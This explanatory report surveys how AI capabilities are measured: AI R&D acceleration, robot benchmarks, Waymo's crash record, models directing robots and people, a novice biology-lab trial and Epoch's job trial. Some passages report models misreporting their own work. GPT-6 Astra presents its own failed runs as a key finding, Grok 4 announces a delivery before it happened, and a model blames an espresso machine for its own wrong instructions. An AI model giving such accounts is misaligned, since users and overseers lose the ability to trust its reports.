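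With only a few models on the chart, a sudden jump can look like a steeper slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models could show a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old pace, but argues that the unreleased models on METR's chart rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than a slope 1.9 times as steep.

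Ho and colleagues had tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. It detected real doublings within two or three months, so they recommend using it to prompt further investigation. METR's confidence interval makes chance an unlikely explanation for its result, but it doesn't account for mistakes in the choice of tests or trend.

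Even if the acceleration is real, the index doesn't show what caused it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR based that judgement on much more than the index, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

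The forum post *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, only later. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, since the agents of that time weren't good enough. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the gains of late 2025, so the two explanations may both be partly right. They lead to different forecasts, because a new training method gives a boost that may not be repeated, whereas AI that improves AI research could keep adding to the pace.

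METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", and Lorica (2026) also warns in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the findings may not apply to more complex work. AP (2026) left out this qualification when it summarized the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Epoch AI's April report found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify. Progress hadn't sped up on the fourth, which is based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Only about a year of WeirdML data predated reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. But if the pace can differ between two kinds of programming test, a doubling on an index is weak evidence of how fast models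 are improving at work the index doesn't cover.

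## Robot benchmarks: why physical competence is harder to test

Robot benchmarks measure how well robots do physical tasks, such as clearing a table or folding a towel, in simulation or on real hardware. An evaluator can give a language model the same task thousands of times overnight, but a real robot does its trials one at a time, and no two are exactly alike. Robot evaluators therefore either work with far less data or rely on simulations that may not match reality.

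### What a physical trial costs

When a laboratory tests how well a robot loads a dishwasher, someone has to put the dirty plates back where they were after every attempt. Gripper pads wear down and plates chip, so the fiftieth trial isn't quite the same test as the first. A second laboratory that repeats the experiment will have different lighting and camera angles, and its robot may differ slightly even if it is the same model. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) give such differences in *RoboArena* as reasons why standardized robot tests usually cover only a few tasks. They also needed a robot repaired while building their own testing network.

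A robot that fails a task can also do physical damage, such as smashing a glass or breaking its own arm, whereas a language model that fails a bookkeeping task produces a bad spreadsheet. Atreya and colleagues therefore screen each new *controller*, the software that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A trained evaluator runs it on a few tasks, ready to intervene, before other laboratories try it on their robots.

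Developers need these trials because the usual measures of how well a controller has learned its training data don't indicate whether it will succeed. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes this problem and calls evaluation one of the biggest bottlenecks in training real robots.

A robot's score also depends on both its controller and its body. *RoboDojo* (2026) tests 10 controllers on 18 real tasks using three kinds of robot. To help separate the two effects, it also has people with more than 1,500 hours of practice operate the same robots remotely under the same task constraints. If a skilled person can do a task with those arms and grippers, weak hardware can't explain a controller's failure. This partly answers the objection that models lose points on physical tests because of their "actuators".

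### Twenty trials or two thousand

RoboDojo gives each controller 10 trials per task, and even 20 leave a wide margin of error. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, its observed success rate *p* is 0.8. A standard formula for the 95% interval (Wilson's) is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96. Here that gives (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or about 58% to 92%. The robot might fail two times in five or one time in twelve.

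| Successes | 95% interval | Robot time at six minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58–92% | 2 hours |
| 160 of 200 | 74–85% | 20 hours |
| 1,600 of 2,000 | 78–82% | 200 hours |

The times don't include resetting and repairs. METR runs each model six times on each of 228 tasks, for a total of 1,368 runs, and can do many of them at once.

Comparing two robots takes even more trials. If one robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials and the other in 12, the difference could easily be due to chance. A laboratory would need about 290 trials of each robot on a single task to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 80% and 70%.

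To measure a robot's general competence, testing many different tasks matters more than repeating each one. One attempt at each of 20 randomly chosen household tasks would estimate the robot's average success rate across all household tasks about as precisely as 20 attempts at loading a dishwasher would estimate its success rate at that one task. But each new task needs different objects and another setup, so it is easier to repeat a few.

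### BEHAVIOR: household tasks in simulation

In simulation, a robot can break a plate without doing real damage, and a program can restore it. BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark run from Stanford University, also has an unusually clear rule for choosing tasks. Its builders collected about 2,000 activities from WikiHow articles and surveys of how people spend their time (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They then asked 1,461 people in the US what they wanted robots to do for them, and got 50 ratings on a 10-point scale for each activity. The benchmark consists of the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from an earlier version.

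This is much better than collecting whatever tasks are convenient, which Raji and colleagues criticized in older benchmarks. Still, the choice reflects what online survey respondents would like to hand over to robots. Choosing tasks by hours or wages would put more paid physical work on the list.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition, used 50 of the tasks in 2025 and 100 in 2026. The simulated robot has a moving base, two arms, and cameras on its head and wrists. It has to search across rooms and handle many objects, and some tasks involve cooking, slicing or pouring. In 2026, the time limit for a run was 1.5 times the average time people took when operating the robot remotely.

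The main measure, the Q-score, gives partial credit. Suppose the goal is to put away four plates, either all in the cupboard or all in the dishwasher. A robot that puts three in the cupboard and one in the dishwasher has met three of the four conditions for the first option and one for the second. The Q-score uses the better match, so the robot gets 0.75. The run counts as a failure under the other measure, which is the share of runs in which the robot completes the whole task.

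Partial credit helps distinguish between robots that rarely finish a task, but it can make them look more useful than they are. For example, a robot that cooks a meal but leaves the stove on might still score well.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives the 2025 results, and *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 results. The scores below come from hidden test cases.

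| Year | Team | Q-score | Full task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025 | Comet | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2026 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 2026 | Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |

Each 2026 percentage comes from 2,000 runs, with 20 hidden cases for each of 100 tasks. The North Star's seven-point lead is therefore too large to be noise, but IF1001's lead over Cyber could be noise.

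The 2026 challenge had twice as many tasks and a tighter time limit, so the two years' results aren't directly comparable. He and colleagues, who built IF1001's system, report that on the original 50 tasks it completed 38.1% of runs on the public test cases, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, even though it had less time.

However, the improvement was on tasks the robots had practised. IF1001 trained on 200 human demonstrations of each task in the challenge. Its system receives the task's identity number and switches between 17 add-ons for groups of tasks and four for picking, placing, opening and closing. In one experiment, the task-group add-ons raised the completion rate from 21.3% to 26.9%. This is a sensible way to win the challenge, but the score doesn't measure how well the robot would do a chore it had never trained on. The organizers could test this by holding back some of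 the 900 other activities in BEHAVIOR-1K.

Scores also depend heavily on which runs a team reports. IF1001's system completed 40.9% of runs on the public cases. When He and colleagues took the best result for each case from all their past evaluations, the figure rose to 79.5%, which they describe as an optimistic upper bound. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules forbid submitting results chosen this way, but no such rule applies to a company's video of a robot tidying a kitchen.

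Hidden test cases are another safeguard. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that the A²-MEAS system scored 0.641 on the public cases, but Anyverse's entry, which used that method, scored 0.498 on the hidden ones in the official ranking. A²-MEAS may have been fitted too closely to the public cases, because IF1001 scored almost the same on both sets, so the hidden cases weren't generally harder. The submitted version of A²-MEAS may also have been different.

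Even simulation can be slow when it models a whole house. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* estimates that 1,000 runs, done one after another without special optimization, would take 1,275 hours. That is about 76 minutes of computing per run to simulate an average of at most about nine minutes of robot time. With better software and eight graphics processors, the full set took 18.1 hours. The challenge organizers lacked the computing power to run the hidden cases for every team, so they ran them only for the top few.

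### How well simulated scores predict real ones

A simulator only approximates friction, soft materials and the way a wet plate slips. Realistic graphics don't show that the approximation is good enough. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should check the approximation by running the same controllers in simulation and in reality.

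Studies that compare simulated and real robot tests usually report the correlation between simulated and real success rates, and the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how badly the simulator misorders the controllers. For each controller, this second statistic takes the largest real performance gap between it and any controller that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps across controllers. Suppose three controllers really succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time. If the simulator swaps the top two, the gaps are 10, 10 and 0 points, an average of about 7. If it swaps the bottom two, the gaps are 0, 40 and 40, an average of about 27.

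*SimFoundry* (2026) reports some of the best results, with a mean correlation of 0.911 and a rank violation of 0.018 (1.8 points). It used different tasks for different groups of controllers so that there would be some successes to compare.

Simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. A simulator that exactly doubled every real rate would have a correlation of 1. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), which tested tasks such as packing a soft toy, simulated and real success rates rose and fell together during training but sometimes differed in value. Part of the difference may be noise, since each version of a controller got only 16 to 27 trials.

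One very weak controller can also make a simulator look better than it is. If five controllers succeed between 50% and 60% of the time and a sixth succeeds 5% of the time, any simulator that gives the sixth a very low score will correlate highly with real results, even if it orders the other five at random. *AnyRank* (2026) found this pattern with seven controllers from RoboArena. The correlation was high across all seven, but simulated trials predicted the order poorly once the weakest controller was excluded. The paper concludes that existing simulators only weakly predict real performance across large and varied sets of starting conditions.

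*RoboWorld* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a model that replaces the physical scene and generates the next camera image after each action. Its ranking of eight controllers closely matched RoboArena's, and the comparison took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The match improved with more trials, which suggests that some of the disagreement elsewhere comes from running too few. A useful check would be whether the rankings still match without the weakest controller.

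In *MESA* (2026), simulated and real rankings were also broadly similar, though two mid-ranked controllers swapped places in one set of tasks. The controllers had received extra training on simulated data. When *MESA* tested versions trained only on real data, they failed so often that it couldn't rank them reliably. The simulation was therefore useful for comparing designs, but not for testing the trained controllers that a laboratory would put on a real robot.

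Individual trials are even harder to predict. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that a real trial and a simulated one may correlate poorly even when they start from the same position. For a steadier prediction, the paper averages the results of 20 simulated trials started from different positions within a two-centimetre square.

So simulation can help developers choose between controllers, but The North Star's 48.2% doesn't estimate how often its robot would finish a chore in a real home. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* tested its basic action model on real robots, with 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings and 20 trials of each task. The model succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 26.7% for π0.5, a widely used controller. With 240 trials per model, that gap is far too large to be chance. But none of the tasks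 required a robot to search a house, so the results don't confirm the BEHAVIOR score.

### RoboArena: blind comparisons in many rooms

RoboArena tests controllers on real robots without trying to make every laboratory alike. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm, mounted on a movable table. For each comparison, a central server assigned an evaluator two of seven controllers without revealing which they were. The evaluator chose a location, arranged objects, wrote an instruction, and ran both controllers from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scored each controller's progress from 0 to 100 and recorded which was better and why.

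Atreya and colleagues collected 612 of these comparisons. The usual way to turn them into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each controller an ability *θ* and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*θ*_A − *θ*_B)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The Bradley-Terry model ignores differences between tasks. If two robots both fail to tie a shoelace, the comparison says little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons statistically into groups, each with its own difficulty *τ*, and let a controller be unusually good or bad at a group. Leaving out that last adjustment, the chance that A wins on a task is

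σ(*θ*_A − *τ*) × (1 − σ(*θ*_B − *τ*))

which is roughly the chance that A succeeds and B fails. If A's ability is 1, B's is 0 and the difficulty is 0, A wins 37% of the time and B wins 13%. If the difficulty is 4, the figures drop to 5% and 2%. An algorithm estimates the abilities, difficulties and groups together from the evaluators' preferences.

To check RoboArena's ranking, evaluators also ran the other five controllers on every task, for 4,284 trials in total, and Atreya and colleagues ranked all seven by average progress. RoboArena predicted this reference ranking much better than a conventional test did, and needed only about 100 comparisons to predict it well. The conventional test used 44 trials per controller across 17 fixed tasks, in a narrower range of settings.

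A controller that ranks first on a laboratory's usual tasks may therefore not do so in new rooms with new objects. The result covers only the controllers' ranking, so it doesn't show how far any controller's success rate falls when the surroundings change. The comparison also favours RoboArena somewhat, because the reference ranking used the same tasks and evaluators and included the trials from the blind comparisons.

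Evaluators often gave two controllers the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved faster. A preference ranking captures that difference, but it has the same weakness as Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, because the top-ranked controller could still be poor. Evaluators also choose their own tasks, so they can set harder ones as robots improve. That keeps the test informative about the latest controllers but makes scores from different years hard to compare.

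The network has grown since 2025, and AnyRank lists 15 controllers. In MESA's November 2026 comparison, π0.5 and π0-FAST performed best both in RoboArena and in simulation. The original RoboArena study used only one kind of arm, mostly on tasks in which nothing else moved, so its ranking is weak evidence of how well controllers would work on robots that walk or catch things.

### Waymo: hundreds of millions of miles of one skill

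Waymo's driverless taxis have a far longer record than any laboratory robot. Waymo reports that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
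|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Only about three serious crashes occurred over these miles, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. With a count of three, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, still far below 58. A test of a few million miles couldn't have shown this difference, because human drivers have only about one such crash every five million miles.

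The comparison required some judgement. Waymo adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles.

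This is very strong evidence of one physical skill, driving. Driving is unusually easy to measure because every taxi ride is another trial and the police already record human crashes. Household robots are harder to compare with people because nobody records how often people make mistakes such as dropping plates.

A crash rate can still miss failures in situations that a car rarely meets. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated incidents of this kind and a video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations an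 "imminent hazard" and barred them. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere; it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Waymo's safety record could not have ruled out these failures, because its human benchmarks exclude freeways and a crash count omits a car that drives into a closure without hitting anything. A person who drives safely on city streets usually knows what a row of traffic cones means on a freeway, but examiners can't assume the same of Waymo's software.

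Even a record this long measures the driving software and the vehicle together. Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, from a time when the fleet had driven 96 million miles. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin when a front wheel came off, though the driving software had made no error.

On Google DeepMind's grid, a self-driving car is a narrow system however well it drives. Waymo's 271 million miles are evidence of one skill, driving on what Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped urban roads. More miles would make the estimate of the crash rate more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the same software could learn a different physical task, such as loading a dishwasher.

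## Language models directing robots and people in physical tasks

A language model can't load a dishwasher by itself, but it may be able to tell a robot or a person how to do it. Tests in which a model directs a robot or a person show how much of its digital competence carries over to physical tasks.

Physical work requires at least knowledge, perception and motor skill. Someone fixing a dripping tap has to know that a worn washer is the likely cause, recognize the washer among the parts on the table, and undo the nut without damaging it. Which of these abilities a test measures in a model depends on what the robot or a human helper does for it.

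Robotics companies often divide the work in a similar way. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes robots in which a language model plans and reasons while a second model, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, controls the robot. The language models in these robots were much smaller than the leading ones because movement was still the main limit on jobs such as folding clothes.

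### Butter-Bench: an errand for a robot without arms

Sharrock and colleagues at the company Andon Labs wanted to test planning and perception without the difficulty of movement, so they used a wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The language model picked one simple action at a time, such as driving forward, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending a message. The robot's own software handled the steering.

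The robot's job is to deliver butter. The benchmark tests five parts of the errand separately, then the whole errand. Each model made five attempts at each task. Three people used a web page to steer the same robot. They had the same tools and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
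| Tell which package probably holds butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Complete the whole errand in 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Gemini succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Opus in 11, a difference too small to show which is better. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be due to chance, even with only three people in the comparison.

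Some of the failures were social. Grok 4, which averaged 23%, announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. The instruction was to deliver the butter and go back to charge. It didn't mention waiting, so the task partly tests whether the operator guesses that the robot is expected to wait. One of the three people apparently failed this task too.

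Models also made spatial errors. On the way to the kitchen, they kept choosing points in a straight line towards it, ignoring the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Opus 4.1's 60% on this task to luck, because its failed attempts happened to move the robot around the corner.

Opus's 0% on the butter question probably understates its ability to identify the right bag. The robot was designed to take movement out of the test, but some remained. In one run, Opus tentatively identified the right bag, then turned the robot too far while trying to get a better view, lost its bearings and stopped trying. It might have passed if it had been asked the same question about a good photo.

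Extra training for robotics did not obviously help. Gemini ER 1.5, a Google model trained to reason about physical scenes, averaged 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the difference is only four attempts out of 30. Three of Gemini ER 1.5's failures on the whole errand came from asking too many questions.

### Newer models and harder robots

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., July 2026) reports tests of twelve models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4, most of them using simulated robots. Each model was given several ways to control the same robot, which helps show what ability a model lacks.

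The models did worst when they controlled the movements directly. They guided a simulated arm step by step through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, and succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of attempts. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the image from the gripper's camera and read off which object was there and how far away it was. Much of the difficulty must have been in judging positions from images, because the cursor didn't explain the task or improve the arm.

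The models also had trouble when the task didn't involve perception. In one such task, they got a map of a hallway but no camera, and had to write out all of a robot dog's movements in advance. They generally struggled at first but improved after a few practice runs. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after 20 practice runs.

Language models did much better at the kitchen tasks when a VLA proposed movements that they could accept, change or replace. On familiar tasks, however, every pair did worse than the VLA alone, partly because the language models overrode good movements. Mythos Preview and the VLA together solved a significant share of three new tasks that the VLA never completed by itself. This is modest evidence, from 36 attempts per model, that a language model can help a robot with tasks its controller hasn't learned.

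Speed is a separate obstacle for robots that have to balance. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while a model generated its next command, but a real robot would have fallen over during the wait.

Trials on a real robot dog were informal, but no model completed a single loop of the office corridors. In one run, Opus 4.6 recognized a small bin, wrongly concluded that it was out of the way, and walked the robot into it. The robot then dragged the bin for a couple of metres. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small, openly available models navigated well but failed to follow the rules of the task or end it properly.

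### Physical tasks that are mostly programming

Models have done far better when the hard part of a robot task is writing software. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed. Because there was only one team in each condition, some of the difference could come from who was on each team.

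Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat the programming tasks without a human team. A researcher only plugged in the laptop and approved commands. Opus 4.7 took a total of 9 minutes 35 seconds on four tasks that both human teams had completed, such as connecting to the robot's camera. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes on these tasks, and the team without it 361.

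Opus 4.7 still couldn't write a program that made the robot bring the ball back. It got the robot behind the ball but controlled the push poorly. The volunteers' programs had also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked. With some practice, the volunteers could push the ball back using a hand controller, because they saw each push go wrong and corrected the next one.

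### Making coffee by photo

A willing person can carry out a model's physical instructions much better than any current robot, so Phil, who posts on the forum LessWrong as philh, took the robot's place in a version of Wozniak's coffee test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Phil stood inside the front door of a London flat, sent Claude photos and followed its simple instructions. Claude had to find the kitchen and get a cup of coffee made.

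The model completed the task with help. It sent Phil into three wrong rooms before the kitchen, and mistook a saucepan for a kettle and cocoa for coffee. It caught the cocoa mistake because it had requested a photo of the jar. It missed the real kettle because it never requested a view of the whole kitchen. Its practical knowledge was better than its visual recognition. It told Phil to push the gas knob in before turning it, and to shut off the gas immediately when the burner didn't light.

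Writing for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa put Sonnet 4.5's "real-world coffee-making time horizon" at only about two minutes. The figure appears to come from a comment under Phil's post. The commenter counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without help: failing to find its way between rooms, confusing two burners, and apparently taking something else for milk bottles. An experienced person, the commenter guessed, would need about 7 minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. That is one serious mistake for every 2.3 minutes of human work. If mistakes occur at a constant rate, the chance of getting through *t* minutes without one is

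*P* = *e*^(−*t*/2.3)

which falls to 50% when *t* = 2.3 × ln 2, or about 1.6 minutes. The commenter gave a 95% interval of 33 seconds to 8 minutes and called the data "extremely bad".

Even the top of that interval is far below the model's time horizon on METR's software tasks, which was about two to three hours. But the interval is based on a count of three mistakes, which is a matter of judgement. If only one of the mistakes were serious enough to count, the same method would give a horizon of 4.9 minutes, with an interval from under a minute to more than three hours, and the gap between the coffee and software horizons would no longer be statistically clear.

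The comparison with people is also uneven. The 7-minute time is for someone using their own eyes and hands, and nobody tested how well a person could direct Phil through photos. Another commenter, who gives remote support for industrial equipment, once needed 20 minutes to discover that a network cable was missing. But Phil sometimes helped Claude, for example by moving the saucepan to the lit burner when Claude didn't notice that it was on the wrong one.

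Commenters later tried other models in their own kitchens. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes. GPT-5.5 succeeded in six minutes, though the kitchen was next to the entrance. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both failed. In one of these attempts, the model repeatedly told its helper to press the wrong button on an espresso machine, then suggested reporting the machine as broken. The kitchens and helpers differed, so these attempts can't be used to rank the models. The successes do show that two minutes is not a general limit for language models. Phil's trial is a useful example of a model that was good at programming and poor at an everyday errand, but it can't establish a trend or support a forecast.

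### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Phil already knew how to make coffee, but the participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) were new to the work they were given. Concern that AI might help novices misuse biology prompted the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five laboratory tasks in four-hour sessions, without human guidance. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a participant was in.

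Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have done anything from cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

That range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the lower rates they observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

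Other results favoured the models:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the second row narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the one in the third row met it. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. The group with models had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps follow one another and an early lead tends to carry over.

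In an analysis chosen after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), so a modest benefit is more likely than none.

### Why the written scores were so much higher

METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3.

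One of the two results tests a model, while the other tests a novice with a model, who may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) helps show how much this matters, because its novices worked entirely on computers. Novices with models beat those without on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices didn't get everything the models could do, but they still gained a large advantage. Novices' inexperience with AI therefore probably doesn't explain the laboratory result by itself, although the two studies used different tasks.

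The trial only partly supports the idea that what was missing was tacit skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. On one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, which is a failure of knowledge. The written tests evidently did not measure some of the knowledge the job required, as well as the manual skill.

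### Testing physical knowledge with questions or video

Written questions avoid the cost of physical trials, but they test only part of the task. The person who writes a question about a leaking pipe has already noticed the leak, chosen the relevant details and described them in the right words. A video leaves more of the perception to the model, but somebody else still decided where to point the camera. Sonnet 4.5 missed the kettle because it didn't ask to see the rest of the kitchen. It could not have made that mistake in a test with a fixed video, because it would have had no way to ask.

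| Test | Who perceives the situation? | Who carries out the movement? |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | The question writer | Nobody |
| Questions about a video | The model, from a view someone else chose | Nobody |
| Coffee by photo | The model, from photos it can request | A person who can already make coffee |
| Butter-Bench | The model, from a camera it can move | The robot's own software |
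| Laboratory trial | The novice, sometimes with photos for the model | The novice |
| Direct control of a robot arm | The model | The model |

A low score on a written test is therefore more informative than a high one. A model can't direct someone to close the right valve without working out which valve that is, but it may get this right in writing and still point to the wrong valve.

Replacing images with text can also show whether perception is a model's weak point. Berman and colleagues replaced the robot's camera images with descriptions written by another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so they had been getting too little from the images. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, which suggests that they were using visual details the descriptions left out. Scores on written questions would not have shown this improvement in the use of images.

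### When a person can supply the hands

A person can stand in for a robot when the task breaks down into actions that most adults can already do, such as opening a cupboard or turning a knob. It also helps if mistakes are easy to see and undo. Phil picked up the cocoa, sent a photo and put it back. The photo would not have helped if the mistake had taken a week to show up, as a mistake that spoils an experiment can.

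Instructions help less when an action takes practice. A model can write "keep everything sterile", but a novice may not notice touching the wrong surface. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach such skills better than text. Among participants with access to models, belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks. The faster progress at growing cells suggests that guidance can still shorten the practice.

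Any test with a human helper also has to separate the helper's competence from the model's. Phil pretended not to know what a kettle was, but had to keep deciding how much to help. Hong and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing novices with and without models, which measures how useful the models are but not how well they could direct a helper who did exactly as told. To measure that, an evaluator could have an expert direct the same novices, also communicating only through photos and messages. If the novices still failed, the cause would be their manual skill or the limits of that communication, and the model's score would be a poor measure of its knowledge.

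## How test scores compare with results in real jobs

In November 2026, six AI models attempted tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own capability index, according to Hong. Epoch's staff analyse data, write reports and design graphics, so their jobs are mostly made up of the digital tasks that benchmarks are supposed to represent.

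### Epoch's trial of its own jobs

An October round of the trial used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

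Epoch judged the models' results by the standards it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

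A model that meets 65% of the requirements may complete hardly any tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. With a 90% chance for each requirement, it would meet all ten 35% of the time, and with a 99% chance, 90% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can improve for a long time without finishing many tasks, then quite suddenly start finishing a lot of them.

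Some of the mistakes would have been hard for a program to catch. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart crammed with information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

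The leading models did best at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse at work that required judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

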